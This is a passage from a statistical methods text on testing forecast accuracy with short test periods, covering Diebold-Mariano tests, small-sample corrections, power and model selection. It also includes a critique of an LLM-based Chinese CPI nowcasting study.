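Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated up to a million pairs of error series with equal true variances and recorded the ratio of their sample variances, which differed only by chance. The ratio that only 5% of pairs exceeded is the threshold for a one-sided test. The table below restates his thresholds as relative MSFEs. An observed relative MSFE is significant at the 5% level only if it is below the value shown.

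| Forecasts scored | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.9 | Error correlation 0.9, and each error correlated 0.5 with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With ten forecasts, a model may score 40% better than the benchmark without being any more accurate, even if the errors are highly correlated. Ashley concludes that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate, and that a 20% reduction in mean squared forecast error typically takes more than 100 observations to become statistically significant.

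In 45 quarters of expansion in the euro area, the historical mean's MSFE was 0.75 times the factor model's. By his thresholds, that difference is significant if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none over time, but far from significant if the correlation between them is 0.5. The two MSFEs are therefore not enough to tell whether the factor model really is worse in expansions.

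These thresholds apply to the gain a researcher observes. If a model's true gain is exactly at the threshold, its observed gain will fall short about half the time. A researcher who wants 80% power therefore needs a longer test period than Ashley's table seems to imply. With an error correlation of 0.9, an observed 20% reduction becomes significant at around 45 forecasts, but a one-sided test needs about 106 to have 80% power to detect a true 20% reduction.

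One of Ashley's examples compares forecasts of US stock prices over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. A time-series model had an MSFE 8% lower than a constant-growth forecast and 16% lower than a no-change forecast. The Diebold-Mariano p-values for these differences were 0.22 and 0.06, so 24 years of quarterly forecasts were not quite enough to establish a 16% improvement at the 5% level.

In another example, on US wheat consumption, a result from only 16 quarters looked much stronger than it was. One model's MSFE was 19% lower than the other's, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, gave a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Such a result was possible in principle because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement was still 15%, but the p-value rose to between 0.03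 and 0.14.

### Forecasts that repeat the same information

Loss differentials are often correlated over time. A constant forecast of 2% for US inflation was too low month after month in 2021 and 2022. A model that anticipated high inflation would have beaten it many times for the same reason, so the later wins would have added less evidence than the first.

If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between loss differentials $k$ periods apart, collecting the covariance terms gives

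$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{P}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{P-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{P}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

The effective sample size is $P$ divided by the expression in square brackets. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring months and halves with each further month of separation, the bracket approaches (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 in a long test period. Thirty-six months then count as about 12 independent ones, and six months count as fewer than three. The better model's chance of ranking first over 36 months falls from 88% to about 76%. Reaching 80% power takes nearly 590 months (about 49 years) instead of 196.

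Long forecast horizons create such correlation even when the forecasts are as good as possible. A forecast made in January for the following January and one made in February for the following February share eleven months of unforeseen events. If each month's news is independent and adds equally to the error, as in a random walk, the correlation between loss differentials $k$ months apart is $(1-k/12)^2$ for forecasts a year ahead. In that case, 36 monthly forecasts give about as much information as five independent ones.

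Comparing forecasts with a simple benchmark can produce loss differentials that are strongly correlated over time at short horizons too. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found clear correlation of this kind when it compared AR(1) forecasts with a rolling average and with a constant 2% in a sample of 44 observations. The strength of the correlation depended heavily on the benchmark. A standard test could not rule out that the loss differentials followed a random walk, in which case their average would not converge over a longer test period. A sample of 44 forecasts can therefore provide much less evidence than its size suggests. The correlation itself is also hard to estimate in a shorter period, since six months contain only five pairs of neighbouring months.

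### Counting wins

Some studies count how often one model beats another instead of averaging the losses, so a single extreme period counts only once. The sign test measures how unlikely the count would be if each model had an even chance of winning each month. The probability that one named model wins five months out of five is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. Since the other model could equally have won all five, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

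No result from five months can be significant at the 5% level, even if a model wins all five. Winning six months out of six gives a p-value of 0.031. To be significant at the 5% level, a model must win at least 10 months out of 12, or 25 out of 36.

Good models seldom win that often. The difference between two squared errors can be factored:

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 + e_2).$$

If $e_1$ is the benchmark's error and $e_2$ the model's, the model wins whenever the two factors have the same sign. For normal errors with mean zero, the probability of this is

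$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{(1+r)^2 - 4c^2 r}}.$$

With $r = 0.83$ and $c = 0.9$, the probability of winning a month is about 57%, so a model with a 17% lower MSFE than the benchmark loses to it in about 43% of months. It wins all five months of a five-month test only about 6% of the time, less than twice as often as a model with no advantage. Over 36 months it wins about 20 on average, well short of the 25 needed.

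The p-value of 0.0625 also requires the months to be independent. If the loss differentials of neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the model that wins one month has about a two-in-three chance of winning the next. If that chance stays the same whatever happened in earlier months, one or the other of two equally good models wins all five months about 20% of the time, since $(2/3)^4$ is 0.198.

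Counting wins also ignores the margin of each win or loss, which MSFEs take into account. A model can win four months out of five by narrow margins and lose the fifth so badly that its MSFE is higher than its competitor's. Someone who can tolerate frequent small errors but not a large one should not choose a model by its number of wins.

### The best of many models

Most forecasting studies compare more than two models, and the model ranked first out of many has usually been lucky as well as accurate. Suppose that ten models are equally accurate, and that each beats the benchmark in any month with probability one half. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten beats the benchmark in all five months would be $1-(31/32)^{10}$, or 27%. With twenty models it would be 47%. Models measured against the same benchmark tend to beat it in the same months, which lowers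 these figures, but five wins in five months are still much weaker evidence for the best of ten models than for the only model tested.

The same happens with average losses. Among ten equally accurate models whose scores vary independently, the best score is about 1.5 standard errors better than that model's expected score. Over six quarters, that is around 0.6 standard deviations of the loss differential, three times the true advantage assumed in the first table. The apparent lead would tend to disappear on new data.

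The best model can easily score worse than one of the others by chance. In the next table, one model is better than each of the others by 0.2 standard deviations of the loss differential, and the others are equally good. The correlation between scores is the same for every pair of models.

| Models compared | Forecasts scored | Best model ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 69% |
| 10 | 6 | 25% |
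| 10 | 36 | 58% |
| 10 | 120 | 92% |
| 19 | 19 | 30% |

The last row matches the size of the test by Shang and colleagues, who compared 19 VARs on at most 19 quarters. If their best VAR were better than the others by the amount assumed here, it would come first about three times in ten. That is much more often than the one in nineteen expected by chance, but some other model would still come first more often than not. Their results are stronger evidence if the same model leads on several measures, though luck affects measures that use the same quarters in much the same way.

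Reporting a group of leading models is more honest than naming a single winner. The model confidence set is a procedure that removes models one at a time until a test can no longer distinguish between those that remain. It is designed to keep the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* found that, in test periods of four years or more, the procedure usually kept the best model considerably more often than intended. A short test period tends to leave many models in the set.

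Published tables do not always include every model the researcher tried. A researcher may have tested several sets of inputs or several ways of treating 2020 before settling on the version in the paper. If those choices depended on scores from the test period, the published winner was selected from more models than the paper reports, and that larger number is the one that matters.

### A test on Chinese consumer prices

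In *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series*, Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025) forecast China's consumer price index (CPI) using posts from a popular Chinese social media site, and they report separate scores for two parts of a five-year sample. They use ChatGPT and versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, to estimate the inflation that the posts imply, which gives them a daily substitute for the monthly official figure.

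The method then combines two models. An autoregression with extra inputs predicts the monthly CPI from its own past, numerical summaries of the posts and other economic data. A vector autoregression does the same for the daily substitute. The correlation of their errors links the two models. If the posts point to higher inflation than the daily model predicted, the method can adjust the monthly forecast as well.

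The dates of the two sub-periods are not entirely clear. The main text gives January 2019 to December 2021 (36 months) and January 2022 to December 2023 (24 months), but an appendix lists 36 observations for each. The text data cover only 60 months, so two 36-month periods must share at least 12. If the later sub-period has 36 months and ends in December 2023, it starts in January 2021. It would then include all the months used to test the method in the earlier sub-period, and the two estimation samples would not be separate.

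The test periods are much shorter than the sub-periods. Fan and colleagues hold back the last six months of each sub-period and report scores for windows of two to six months. For the earlier sub-period, the two-month window is November and December 2021, and each longer window adds the preceding month, back to July. The five windows add up to 20 scored months, but they overlap and cover only six different months. The two sub-periods together have 12 different test months.

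Averaging over such windows gives the latest months most of the weight. If a reader takes a plain average of the five MSFEs, each month has the following share:

| Month of 2021 | Windows that include it | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1 | 3% |
| August | 2 | 7% |
| September | 3 | 12% |
| October | 4 | 19% |
| November | 5 | 29% |
| December | 5 | 29% |

November and December account for 58% of the average, compared with 33% if all six months counted equally. An average of RMSEs is similarly weighted toward these two months.

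In the earlier sub-period, the proposed method has a lower RMSE than a plain AR when averaged over the test windows, but the AR has the lower RMSE in the five-month and six-month windows. The method's lead comes entirely from the shorter windows, which contain only September to December. The six-month window is the best single summary of the sub-period because it uses all the available test data and counts each month once. Six months are far too few to show that either method is better.

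Fan and colleagues also report how often each method gets the sign of the price change wrong. These rates are less precise than they look, because one wrong sign gives an error rate of 25% over four months, 20% over five and 17% over six. In the earlier sub-period, the proposed method has one wrong sign in each of these windows and none in the two shorter ones. The simplest explanation is a single miss in September 2021 that is counted in all three windows.

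September 2021 was also an unusual month for judging a forecast's sign. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Consumer Prices for September 2021* (2021) reports that consumer prices were flat compared with August, as a 0.7% fall in food prices offset a 0.2% rise in other prices. If the forecasts are for the monthly change, any forecast other than exactly zero has the wrong sign, so the method's only error may not be a failure. A rival method with two wrong signs in six months would have twice the error rate because of one extra month. If the two methods disagreed only in that month, a sign test would give a p-value of 1.

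The proposed method also uses newer data than the AR it is compared with. It uses posts from the month it is forecasting, which is reasonable for a nowcast because the official figure for September 2021 did not appear until 15 October. A plain AR uses only past prices, so part of any difference in accuracy comes from the newer data rather than from a better way of using the same data.

A separate concern is that the version of ChatGPT that labelled the posts is newer than the test months, so it may have learned from text that describes what prices did next. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) show in *ChatMacro* how much this can matter when ChatGPT itself forecasts US inflation. When they prompted it to forecast past periods as if it did not know the outcome, its accuracy was comparable to that of existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. The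 effect on the Chinese results may well be smaller, because labelling a post is a narrower task than forecasting inflation. Testing on months after the model's training would remove the doubt.

Fan and colleagues have better evidence than the sub-period scores. On their full sample, they test windows of 8 to 15 months ending in December 2023 and report practical advantages for their method. They also derive its large-sample properties, construct prediction intervals and check the method in simulations, where they know the true process and can create as many test periods as they need. The derivations and simulations can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real data are needed to show whether they hold for Chinese prices, and the longest test on real data is 15 months. By Ashley's thresholds, even with an error correlation of 0.9, a relative MSFE would have to fall to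 somewhere between 0.59 and 0.71 to be significant over 15 months. The eight windows overlap, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

The sub-period scores can still serve as a rough check for serious failure. Six months would have been enough to suggest a problem if the method had missed every sign or had an RMSE several times the AR's. But the scores cannot establish that the method beats an AR in either sub-period, or that its advantage changed between them. Comparing the sub-periods is harder than assessing one alone, because both averages are uncertain. With six independent forecasts in each and the same $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{1/6+1/6}$, or about $0.58\sigma$, as large as for a single average over three months.

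A later version of the study, *LLM-Powered Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025), drops the CPI from its title and presents the method as a general one for time series. Its abstract calls the Chinese inflation data a "noisy real data example".

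## Tests of equal accuracy with few observations

To test whether two forecasts are equally accurate, a researcher has to estimate the average loss differential, how much the differentials vary, and how strongly they are correlated over time, all from the same few observations. The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test, the usual choice in forecasting studies, treats the estimates of variation and correlation as exact. This matters little with several hundred forecasts. But with 25 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the original version of the test can find a significant difference between equally accurate forecasts about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

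### Building the statistic

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test in 1995. Its hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero, $E[d_t]=0$. The researcher averages the $P$ loss differentials to get $\bar d$ and then estimates their autocovariances, which measure how differentials $j$ periods apart move together:

$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P-j}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t+j}-\bar d).$$

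The autocovariances add up to an estimate of the long-run variance. Diebold and Mariano used the first $h-1$ of them, because the errors of the best possible forecasts $h$ periods ahead are uncorrelated beyond that point:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j.$$

The test statistic is the average divided by its estimated standard error,

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/P}},$$

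and the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In the invented euro area example, the four loss differentials were 0.21, −12.00, −135.00 and −132.84. A nowcast counts as $h=1$, so the variance estimate is $\hat\gamma_0$, or 4,117. The statistic is $-69.9/\sqrt{4117/4} = -2.18$, so the model is significantly better under the original test. The ordinary t-test found no significant difference. The original test rejects equal accuracy more easily because it divides the sum of squares by four instead of three and takes its critical value from the normal distribution, as if the variance were known and not estimated from four observations.

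### A variance estimate that can be negative

Forecasts more than one period ahead make the problem worse. The deviations $d_t-\bar d$ always sum to zero, so if a researcher includes every autocovariance, the estimate is

$$\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{P-1}\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{P}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{P}(d_t-\bar d)\Big)^2 = 0.$$

Adding more lags therefore tends to pull the variance estimate towards zero, which makes the statistic too large. In the extreme case of 12 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the formula uses all 11 available autocovariances, so the estimated variance is exactly zero and the statistic is undefined.

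The estimate can also be negative. Suppose two forecasts made two months ahead have loss differentials of 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1 over six months. One forecast is worse every month, by 2 on average. $\hat\gamma_0$ is 1 and $\hat\gamma_1$ is −5/6, so the estimated variance is −2/3 and has no real square root.

Researchers can prevent this by giving distant autocovariances less weight. The Bartlett kernel uses weights that fall in a straight line:

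$$\hat\sigma^2_B = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{M-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{M}\Big)\hat\gamma_j.$$

$M$ is the bandwidth, and a bandwidth of 1 leaves only $\hat\gamma_0$. The estimate is never negative, and in the six-month example it is 1/6 with $M=4$. It can still be far from the true value, and changing the kernel does not by itself make 1.96 the right critical value.

### Corrections for short test periods

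David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a simple correction in 1997. They multiply the original statistic by a factor that offsets the downward bias in the variance,

$$DM^{*} = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}},$$

and compare the result with a t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. For $h=1$ this is exactly the ordinary t-test. For 36 monthly forecasts a year ahead, the factor shrinks the statistic by about a third. The correction works less well at long horizons, because a variance estimate built from many autocovariances is much less reliable than $P-1$ degrees of freedom imply. It also cannot rescue a negative estimate.

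Fixed-smoothing tests build the unreliability into the critical value. The usual theory lets the test period grow until $M$ is a negligible fraction of $P$, at which point the variance estimate becomes exact. As Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, point out, the fraction is never zero in a real sample and may be far from negligible in a short one. The fixed-b approach, which Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang developed in 2005, instead holds $b=M/P$ constant as $P$ grows. The variance estimate then keeps its random error however long the test period, and the critical value allows for it. For the Bartlett kernel, the two-sided 5% critical value is approximately

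$$q(b) = 1.9600 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3.$$

A common rule sets $M$ to $1.3\sqrt P$, rounded up.

The fixed-m approach estimates the long-run variance from slow waves in the loss differentials. It measures how closely they follow a wave that completes one cycle over the test period, then one that completes two, and so on up to $m$:

$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{1}{mP}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{P} d_t\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{P}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{P} d_t\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{P}\Big)^2\right].$$

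Each wave contributes two squared terms, so the statistic approximately follows a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. A common choice for $m$ is the cube root of $P$, rounded down. A similar statistic uses $B$ cosine terms, some of which end halfway through a cycle, and has $B$ degrees of freedom. $B$ is usually $0.4P^{2/3}$, rounded down.

The table gives the 5% critical values under these rules.

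| Forecasts scored | Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | Fixed-b | Fixed-m | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 2.45 | 2.78 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 3.23 | 2.78 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 12.71 |

The tests estimate the variance differently, so the one with the lowest critical value does not necessarily reject most easily. But the critical values for six forecasts show how imprecise a variance estimate from so few observations is. The fixed-m test estimates it from a single wave, which gives only two degrees of freedom.

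Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller avoid estimating autocovariances altogether. Their test, published in 2010, cuts the test period into $q$ consecutive blocks and averages the loss differentials within each. If the blocks are long enough, their averages $\bar d_1,\dots,\bar d_q$ are nearly independent, and an ordinary t-test applies:

$$t = \frac{\bar m}{s_q/\sqrt q}, \qquad \bar m = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\bar d_k, \qquad s_q^2 = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}(\bar d_k-\bar m)^2.$$

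The critical value depends only on the number of blocks. It is 12.71 with two, 4.30 with three, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. Using more blocks lowers the critical value but makes each block shorter, so correlation between neighbouring blocks is more of a problem.

Applied to the four euro area quarters, the tests give very different answers.

| Test | Statistic, ignoring its sign | 5% critical value |
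|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 1.89 | 3.18 |
| Fixed-b | 2.15 | 4.20 |
| Fixed-m | 1.54 | 4.30 |
| Cosine | 1.16 | 12.71 |
| Two blocks | 1.09 | 12.71 |

Only the original test rejects. The fixed-b statistic is almost the same as the original one, and the whole difference in the verdict comes from the critical value. (Two enormous differentials also dominate this example, which is a separate problem that none of these corrections was designed to solve.)

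A permutation test does not need a variance estimate. In its simplest form, the researcher swaps the two forecasts' errors in every combination of periods and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. The four quarters give 16 combinations, and four of them produce a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.25. Döhrn, in *Comparing forecast accuracy in small samples*, found that permutation tests outperformed the DM test in simulations, and that a version based on absolute errors seemed more sensitive than one based on squared errors. Like the sign test, the simple form cannot reject equal accuracy at the 5% level with five observations. It also treats the periods as independent, so it cannot be used for overlapping forecasts a year ahead.

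### How often the tests reject a true hypothesis

Econometricians check tests of equal accuracy by simulating forecasts that are equally accurate by construction. A test at the 5% level should reject equal accuracy in about 5% of the simulations. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone (2020) simulate test periods of 40 or 120 forecasts, each made one period ahead. Across the simulations, the correlation between one period's random error in the series and the next period's ranges from 0 to 0.8.

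At $h=1$ the original test leaves out all autocovariances, so it does not correct for such correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, it rejected 13% of the time even with 120 forecasts, and the distortion was worse with 40. A Bartlett kernel with the usual critical value of 1.96 only partly corrected the distortion. The fixed-b and fixed-m tests rejected close to 5% of the time throughout, as did a bootstrap that obtains its critical values by resampling blocks of the observed loss differentials.

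Shin and Schor simulated more horizons and a shorter test period. One of their forecasts is always zero, and the other is the average of the most recent observations. They chose the true mean of the series so that both forecasts have the same expected squared error. The table shows how often each test rejected the true hypothesis of equal accuracy, averaged over four designs with 5,000 simulated samples each.

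| Test | 25 forecasts, $h=1$ | 25 forecasts, $h=12$ | 75 forecasts, $h=1$ | 75 forecasts, $h=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 6.5% | 34.8% | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.8% | 13.2% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, small bandwidth, normal critical value | 8.8% | 20.0% | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett, large bandwidth, normal critical value | 13.9% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Fixed-b | 4.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
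| Cosine | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Five blocks | 4.6% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Ten blocks | 5.0% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 6.2% |

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction is sufficient in these designs for forecasts one period ahead, but not for forecasts of monthly data a year ahead. At the longer horizon, even the fixed-b test rejects somewhat too often with only 25 forecasts. Ten blocks of two or three months each are far too short when the forecasts overlap by eleven months.

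The original test fails at $h=12$ mainly because it estimates eleven autocovariances from so few observations. The loss differentials in these designs also stay correlated for longer than the test allows, but that explains little of the failure. In a second set of designs, the correlation ends exactly where Diebold and Mariano assumed, and the test still rejected 15.5% of the time with 75 forecasts and 34% with 25.

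The fixed-b row and the row above it use the same variance estimate, so their test statistics are the same. A larger bandwidth captures more of the correlation but makes the estimate noisier, and a critical value of 1.96 does not account for that noise, so raising the bandwidth without changing the critical value can make a test worse.

None of these studies simulated a test period as short as six or twelve months. The fixed-m critical values are exact at any length if the loss differentials are independent and normal, but squared errors are skewed and often correlated. The fixed-b formula is an approximation for long test periods with a given ratio of bandwidth to length, so its critical value of 3.97 for six forecasts is only a rough guide.

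### Correlation too strong for any of the corrections

The corrections also fail when the loss differentials are very persistent. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* compares simulated forecasts over 50 periods. One forecast leaves out a constant and the other leaves out a slow-moving predictor, so the predictor's persistence carries over to the loss differentials. The table shows how often a fixed-b test with a bandwidth of $\sqrt P$ rejected equal accuracy.

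| Correlation of the predictor with its previous value | Forecasts equally accurate | One forecast truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 34% |

The true difference in expected loss is the same in every row of the last column. At a correlation of 0.9 or above, the test rejects more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when they are not, so a rejection is not evidence that their accuracy differs. Widening the bandwidth to the entire test period lowers the false rejection rate at a correlation of 0.9 from 23% to 18%, which is still far too high.

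Persistence of this kind often comes from a poor benchmark, so it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than to show that it beats a decent one.

A change in relative accuracy partway through the test period can also look like persistence. If a model is better during the lockdowns and worse afterwards, the loss differentials lie on one side of their overall average for months and then on the other. The usual variance estimate treats this shift as random variation and is therefore too large, which reduces the test's power. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, measure deviations from a local average instead of the overall one. Their variance estimate is consistent whether or not relative accuracy changes. But a local average needs a reasonable number of neighbouring observations, so the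 method suits a long test period that contains a lockdown better than the lockdown months alone.

### Surveys tested over ten-year periods

To see how much the corrections matter in practice, Coroneo and Iacone tested the US Survey of Professional Forecasters against a no-change forecast. They used the survey's median forecasts of output growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. That gives 20 comparisons in each period. A count of the differences significant at the 5% level, all of them in favour of the survey, looks like this:

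| Period | Quarters | Original test | Fixed-b | Fixed-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| 1997–2006 | 40 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2007–2016 | 40 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1987–2016 | 120 | 16 | 13 | 9 |

Over the three ten-year periods, the number of significant results falls from 27 to 13 with the fixed-b test and to 10 with the fixed-m test. Over the full 30 years, most of the significant results remain significant with the fixed-b test. The results are not independent, because many of the same surprises affect forecasts for neighbouring horizons.

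The unemployment nowcast for 2007–2016 is a clear example of how a significant result disappears. The original statistic is 2.83. It uses no autocovariances, but the loss differentials had a correlation of 0.665 with the previous quarter and 0.298 with the quarter before that. Those two correlations alone, with Bartlett weights for a bandwidth of 6, multiply the estimated variance by

$$1 + 2\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.665 + \tfrac{4}{6}\times 0.298\right) \approx 2.5.$$

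The 40 quarters thus contain about as much information as 16 independent ones, so the statistic falls to around 1.8, close to the 1.81 in the full calculation. Most of the correlation comes from the no-change forecast, whose errors tend to repeat when unemployment rises or falls for several quarters in a row.

Coroneo and Iacone found a similar pattern in the European Central Bank's survey, with 44 quarters of data to the end of 2016. For GDP growth a year ahead, the original statistic of 2.09 is significant at 5%, but the fixed-b and fixed-m statistics, 1.84 and 1.54, are not significant even at 10%. Of six comparisons for growth and inflation, only growth two years ahead is significant at 10% after correction, and only with the fixed-b test.

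Shin and Schor ran seven tests on a single comparison from the US survey, its nowcast of output growth from 2007 to 2016.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Fixed-m | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
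| Cosine | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

They recommend trusting the corrected tests when the results split like this, because those tests control false rejections in short samples. That is sound advice about the strength of the evidence, but it does not make equal accuracy the more likely explanation. The fixed-b and fixed-m tests both reject equal accuracy at the 10% level. Over 1987–2016, the survey's nowcast beats the no-change forecast decisively, with a fixed-b statistic of 4.47. The survey was probably better in 2007–2016 as well, but 40 quarters that include the financial crisis are not enough to establish this at the 5% level.

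### Choosing the bandwidth

The researcher must choose $M$ or $m$ in every fixed-smoothing test. A larger $M$, or a smaller $m$, brings false rejections closer to 5% but reduces power. Coroneo and Iacone set $M$ to $\sqrt P$, rounded down, because it performed well in preliminary simulations. Lazarus, Lewis, Stock and Watson (2018) derived the rule of $1.3\sqrt P$ by weighing false rejections against lost power. With 40 quarters, the two rules give bandwidths of 6 and 9 and critical values of 2.41 and 2.64. Lazarus and colleagues also recommend $0.2P^{2/3}$ for $m$, but this rounds down to zero for fewer than 12 forecasts, so it cannot be used for a six-month test period.

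Shin and Schor's software plots this trade-off by calculating the fixed-b test at each bandwidth and simulating the excess false rejections and the loss of power. For the survey's growth nowcast in 2007–2016, the test rejects equal accuracy only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3. At a bandwidth of 4, the statistic is 2.24, just below the critical value of 2.26. For unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead in 1987–1996, the test rejects at every bandwidth in the plot.

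A researcher who tries several bandwidths and reports the most favourable one brings back the false rejections that the correction removed. It is safest to choose the bandwidth rule before calculating the statistic and to use the plot only as a check. A result that changes from one bandwidth to the next is weak evidence for or against equal accuracy.

### When one model contains the other

Many comparisons are between nested models, where the larger model becomes the smaller one if some of its coefficients are zero. An AR(1) with a slope of zero, for example, forecasts a constant. If the extra coefficients are zero, the two forecasts become identical as the estimation sample grows. The loss differential then shrinks towards zero along with its variance, and the DM statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. None of the short-sample corrections addresses this problem.

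For nested models, researchers can use special critical values or, following Giacomini and White, test a hypothesis about forecasting methods with an estimation sample of limited length. Because the estimates then never fully converge, the loss differential keeps some variance and the DM test remains valid, including with fixed-b or fixed-m critical values.

Two methods can be equally accurate even when one of them omits a coefficient that is not zero. Suppose that a series has a true mean of 0.2 and independent shocks with variance 1. A forecast of zero omits the mean, which adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to its expected squared error. A forecast equal to the average of the last 25 observations includes an estimate of the mean, and the estimation error adds $1/25 = 0.04$. A DM test of equal accuracy is correct not to reject in this case, but that result does not show that the extra coefficient, here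 the mean, is zero.

### Correct size and the ability to detect a difference

A test can have the right size and still be almost useless. For example, rejecting equal accuracy whenever a twenty-sided die lands on 1 gives a false rejection rate of 5%, but it also detects any real difference only 5% of the time. Corrected tests on very short periods have power close to this 5%.

If the loss differentials are independent and normal, the power of the fixed-m test can be calculated exactly. The table shows its power when the true advantage is 0.2 standard deviations of the loss differential, and the advantage needed for 80% power.

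| Forecasts scored | Power against an advantage of 0.2 | Advantage needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 12 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 6% | 2.3 |

If both forecasts' errors are normal with mean zero, an advantage of 1.1 or 2.3 standard deviations is impossible under squared loss. Even a perfect forecast would have an advantage of only 0.71 standard deviations, because the benchmark's squared errors vary so much. Squared errors are not normally distributed, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that no realistic improvement would give the fixed-m test good power over six or even twelve months.

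Simulations by Shin and Schor also show low power in longer test periods. With 75 forecasts one period ahead, the fixed-b test detected a real difference 12.7% of the time. With 25 forecasts, the average over the same designs in their appendix is 6% one period ahead and 3% twelve periods ahead. The 3% is below the 5% rate at which the test is meant to reject a true hypothesis. But the differences in these designs were small. One period ahead, the better forecast's expected MSFE was only about 3% lower, so power reached only 81% with 1,000 forecasts.

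The corrections reduce power very little. To compare the tests fairly, Shin and Schor adjusted every critical value so that each test rejected a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time. With 75 forecasts one period ahead, the original test then had a power of 8.6%, compared with 12.7% for the fixed-b test. The original test finds more significant differences in long-horizon comparisons mainly because it produces more false positives. The block test does lose power when there are few blocks. With 1,000 forecasts one period ahead, its power was 19% with two blocks and 71% with ten.

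A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate. The study of strong dependence gives an example from euro area inflation between 2010 and 2020. One quarter ahead, an AR(1) had an MSFE of 0.135, while a constant forecast of 2% had an MSFE of 1.418, more than ten times as high. Yet the DM test failed to reject equal accuracy, because the constant forecast's losses were so persistent.

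A model's advantage may persist even if it is significant in one sub-period and not in the next. The survey's growth nowcast was significantly better than no change at the 5% level in 1987–1996 but not in 2007–2016 after correction. Coroneo and Iacone note that greater volatility in the later decade may have made rejection harder. To show that the advantage changed, a researcher would have to test the difference between the averages for the two sub-periods.

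Some researchers keep the simpler of two models unless a test rejects equal accuracy. In simulations, *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* found some gains in accuracy from this practice in small samples. The practice can be reasonable, since a simple model has fewer parameters to estimate and often takes less work to maintain, but it is based on a preference for simplicity, not on evidence that the models are equally good.

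A confidence interval shows more clearly than a test result whether forecasts are about equally accurate or there are too few data to tell. For the four euro area quarters, the t-test gives a 95% interval for the expected loss differential of about −188 to +48. The interval includes zero, but it also includes differences larger than the benchmark's MSFE over those quarters, which was 77. Evidence of equal accuracy would require the whole interval to lie within a margin too small to matter to the user, and the researcher would have to choose that margin before seeing the scores.

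## When one or two quarters dominate the comparison

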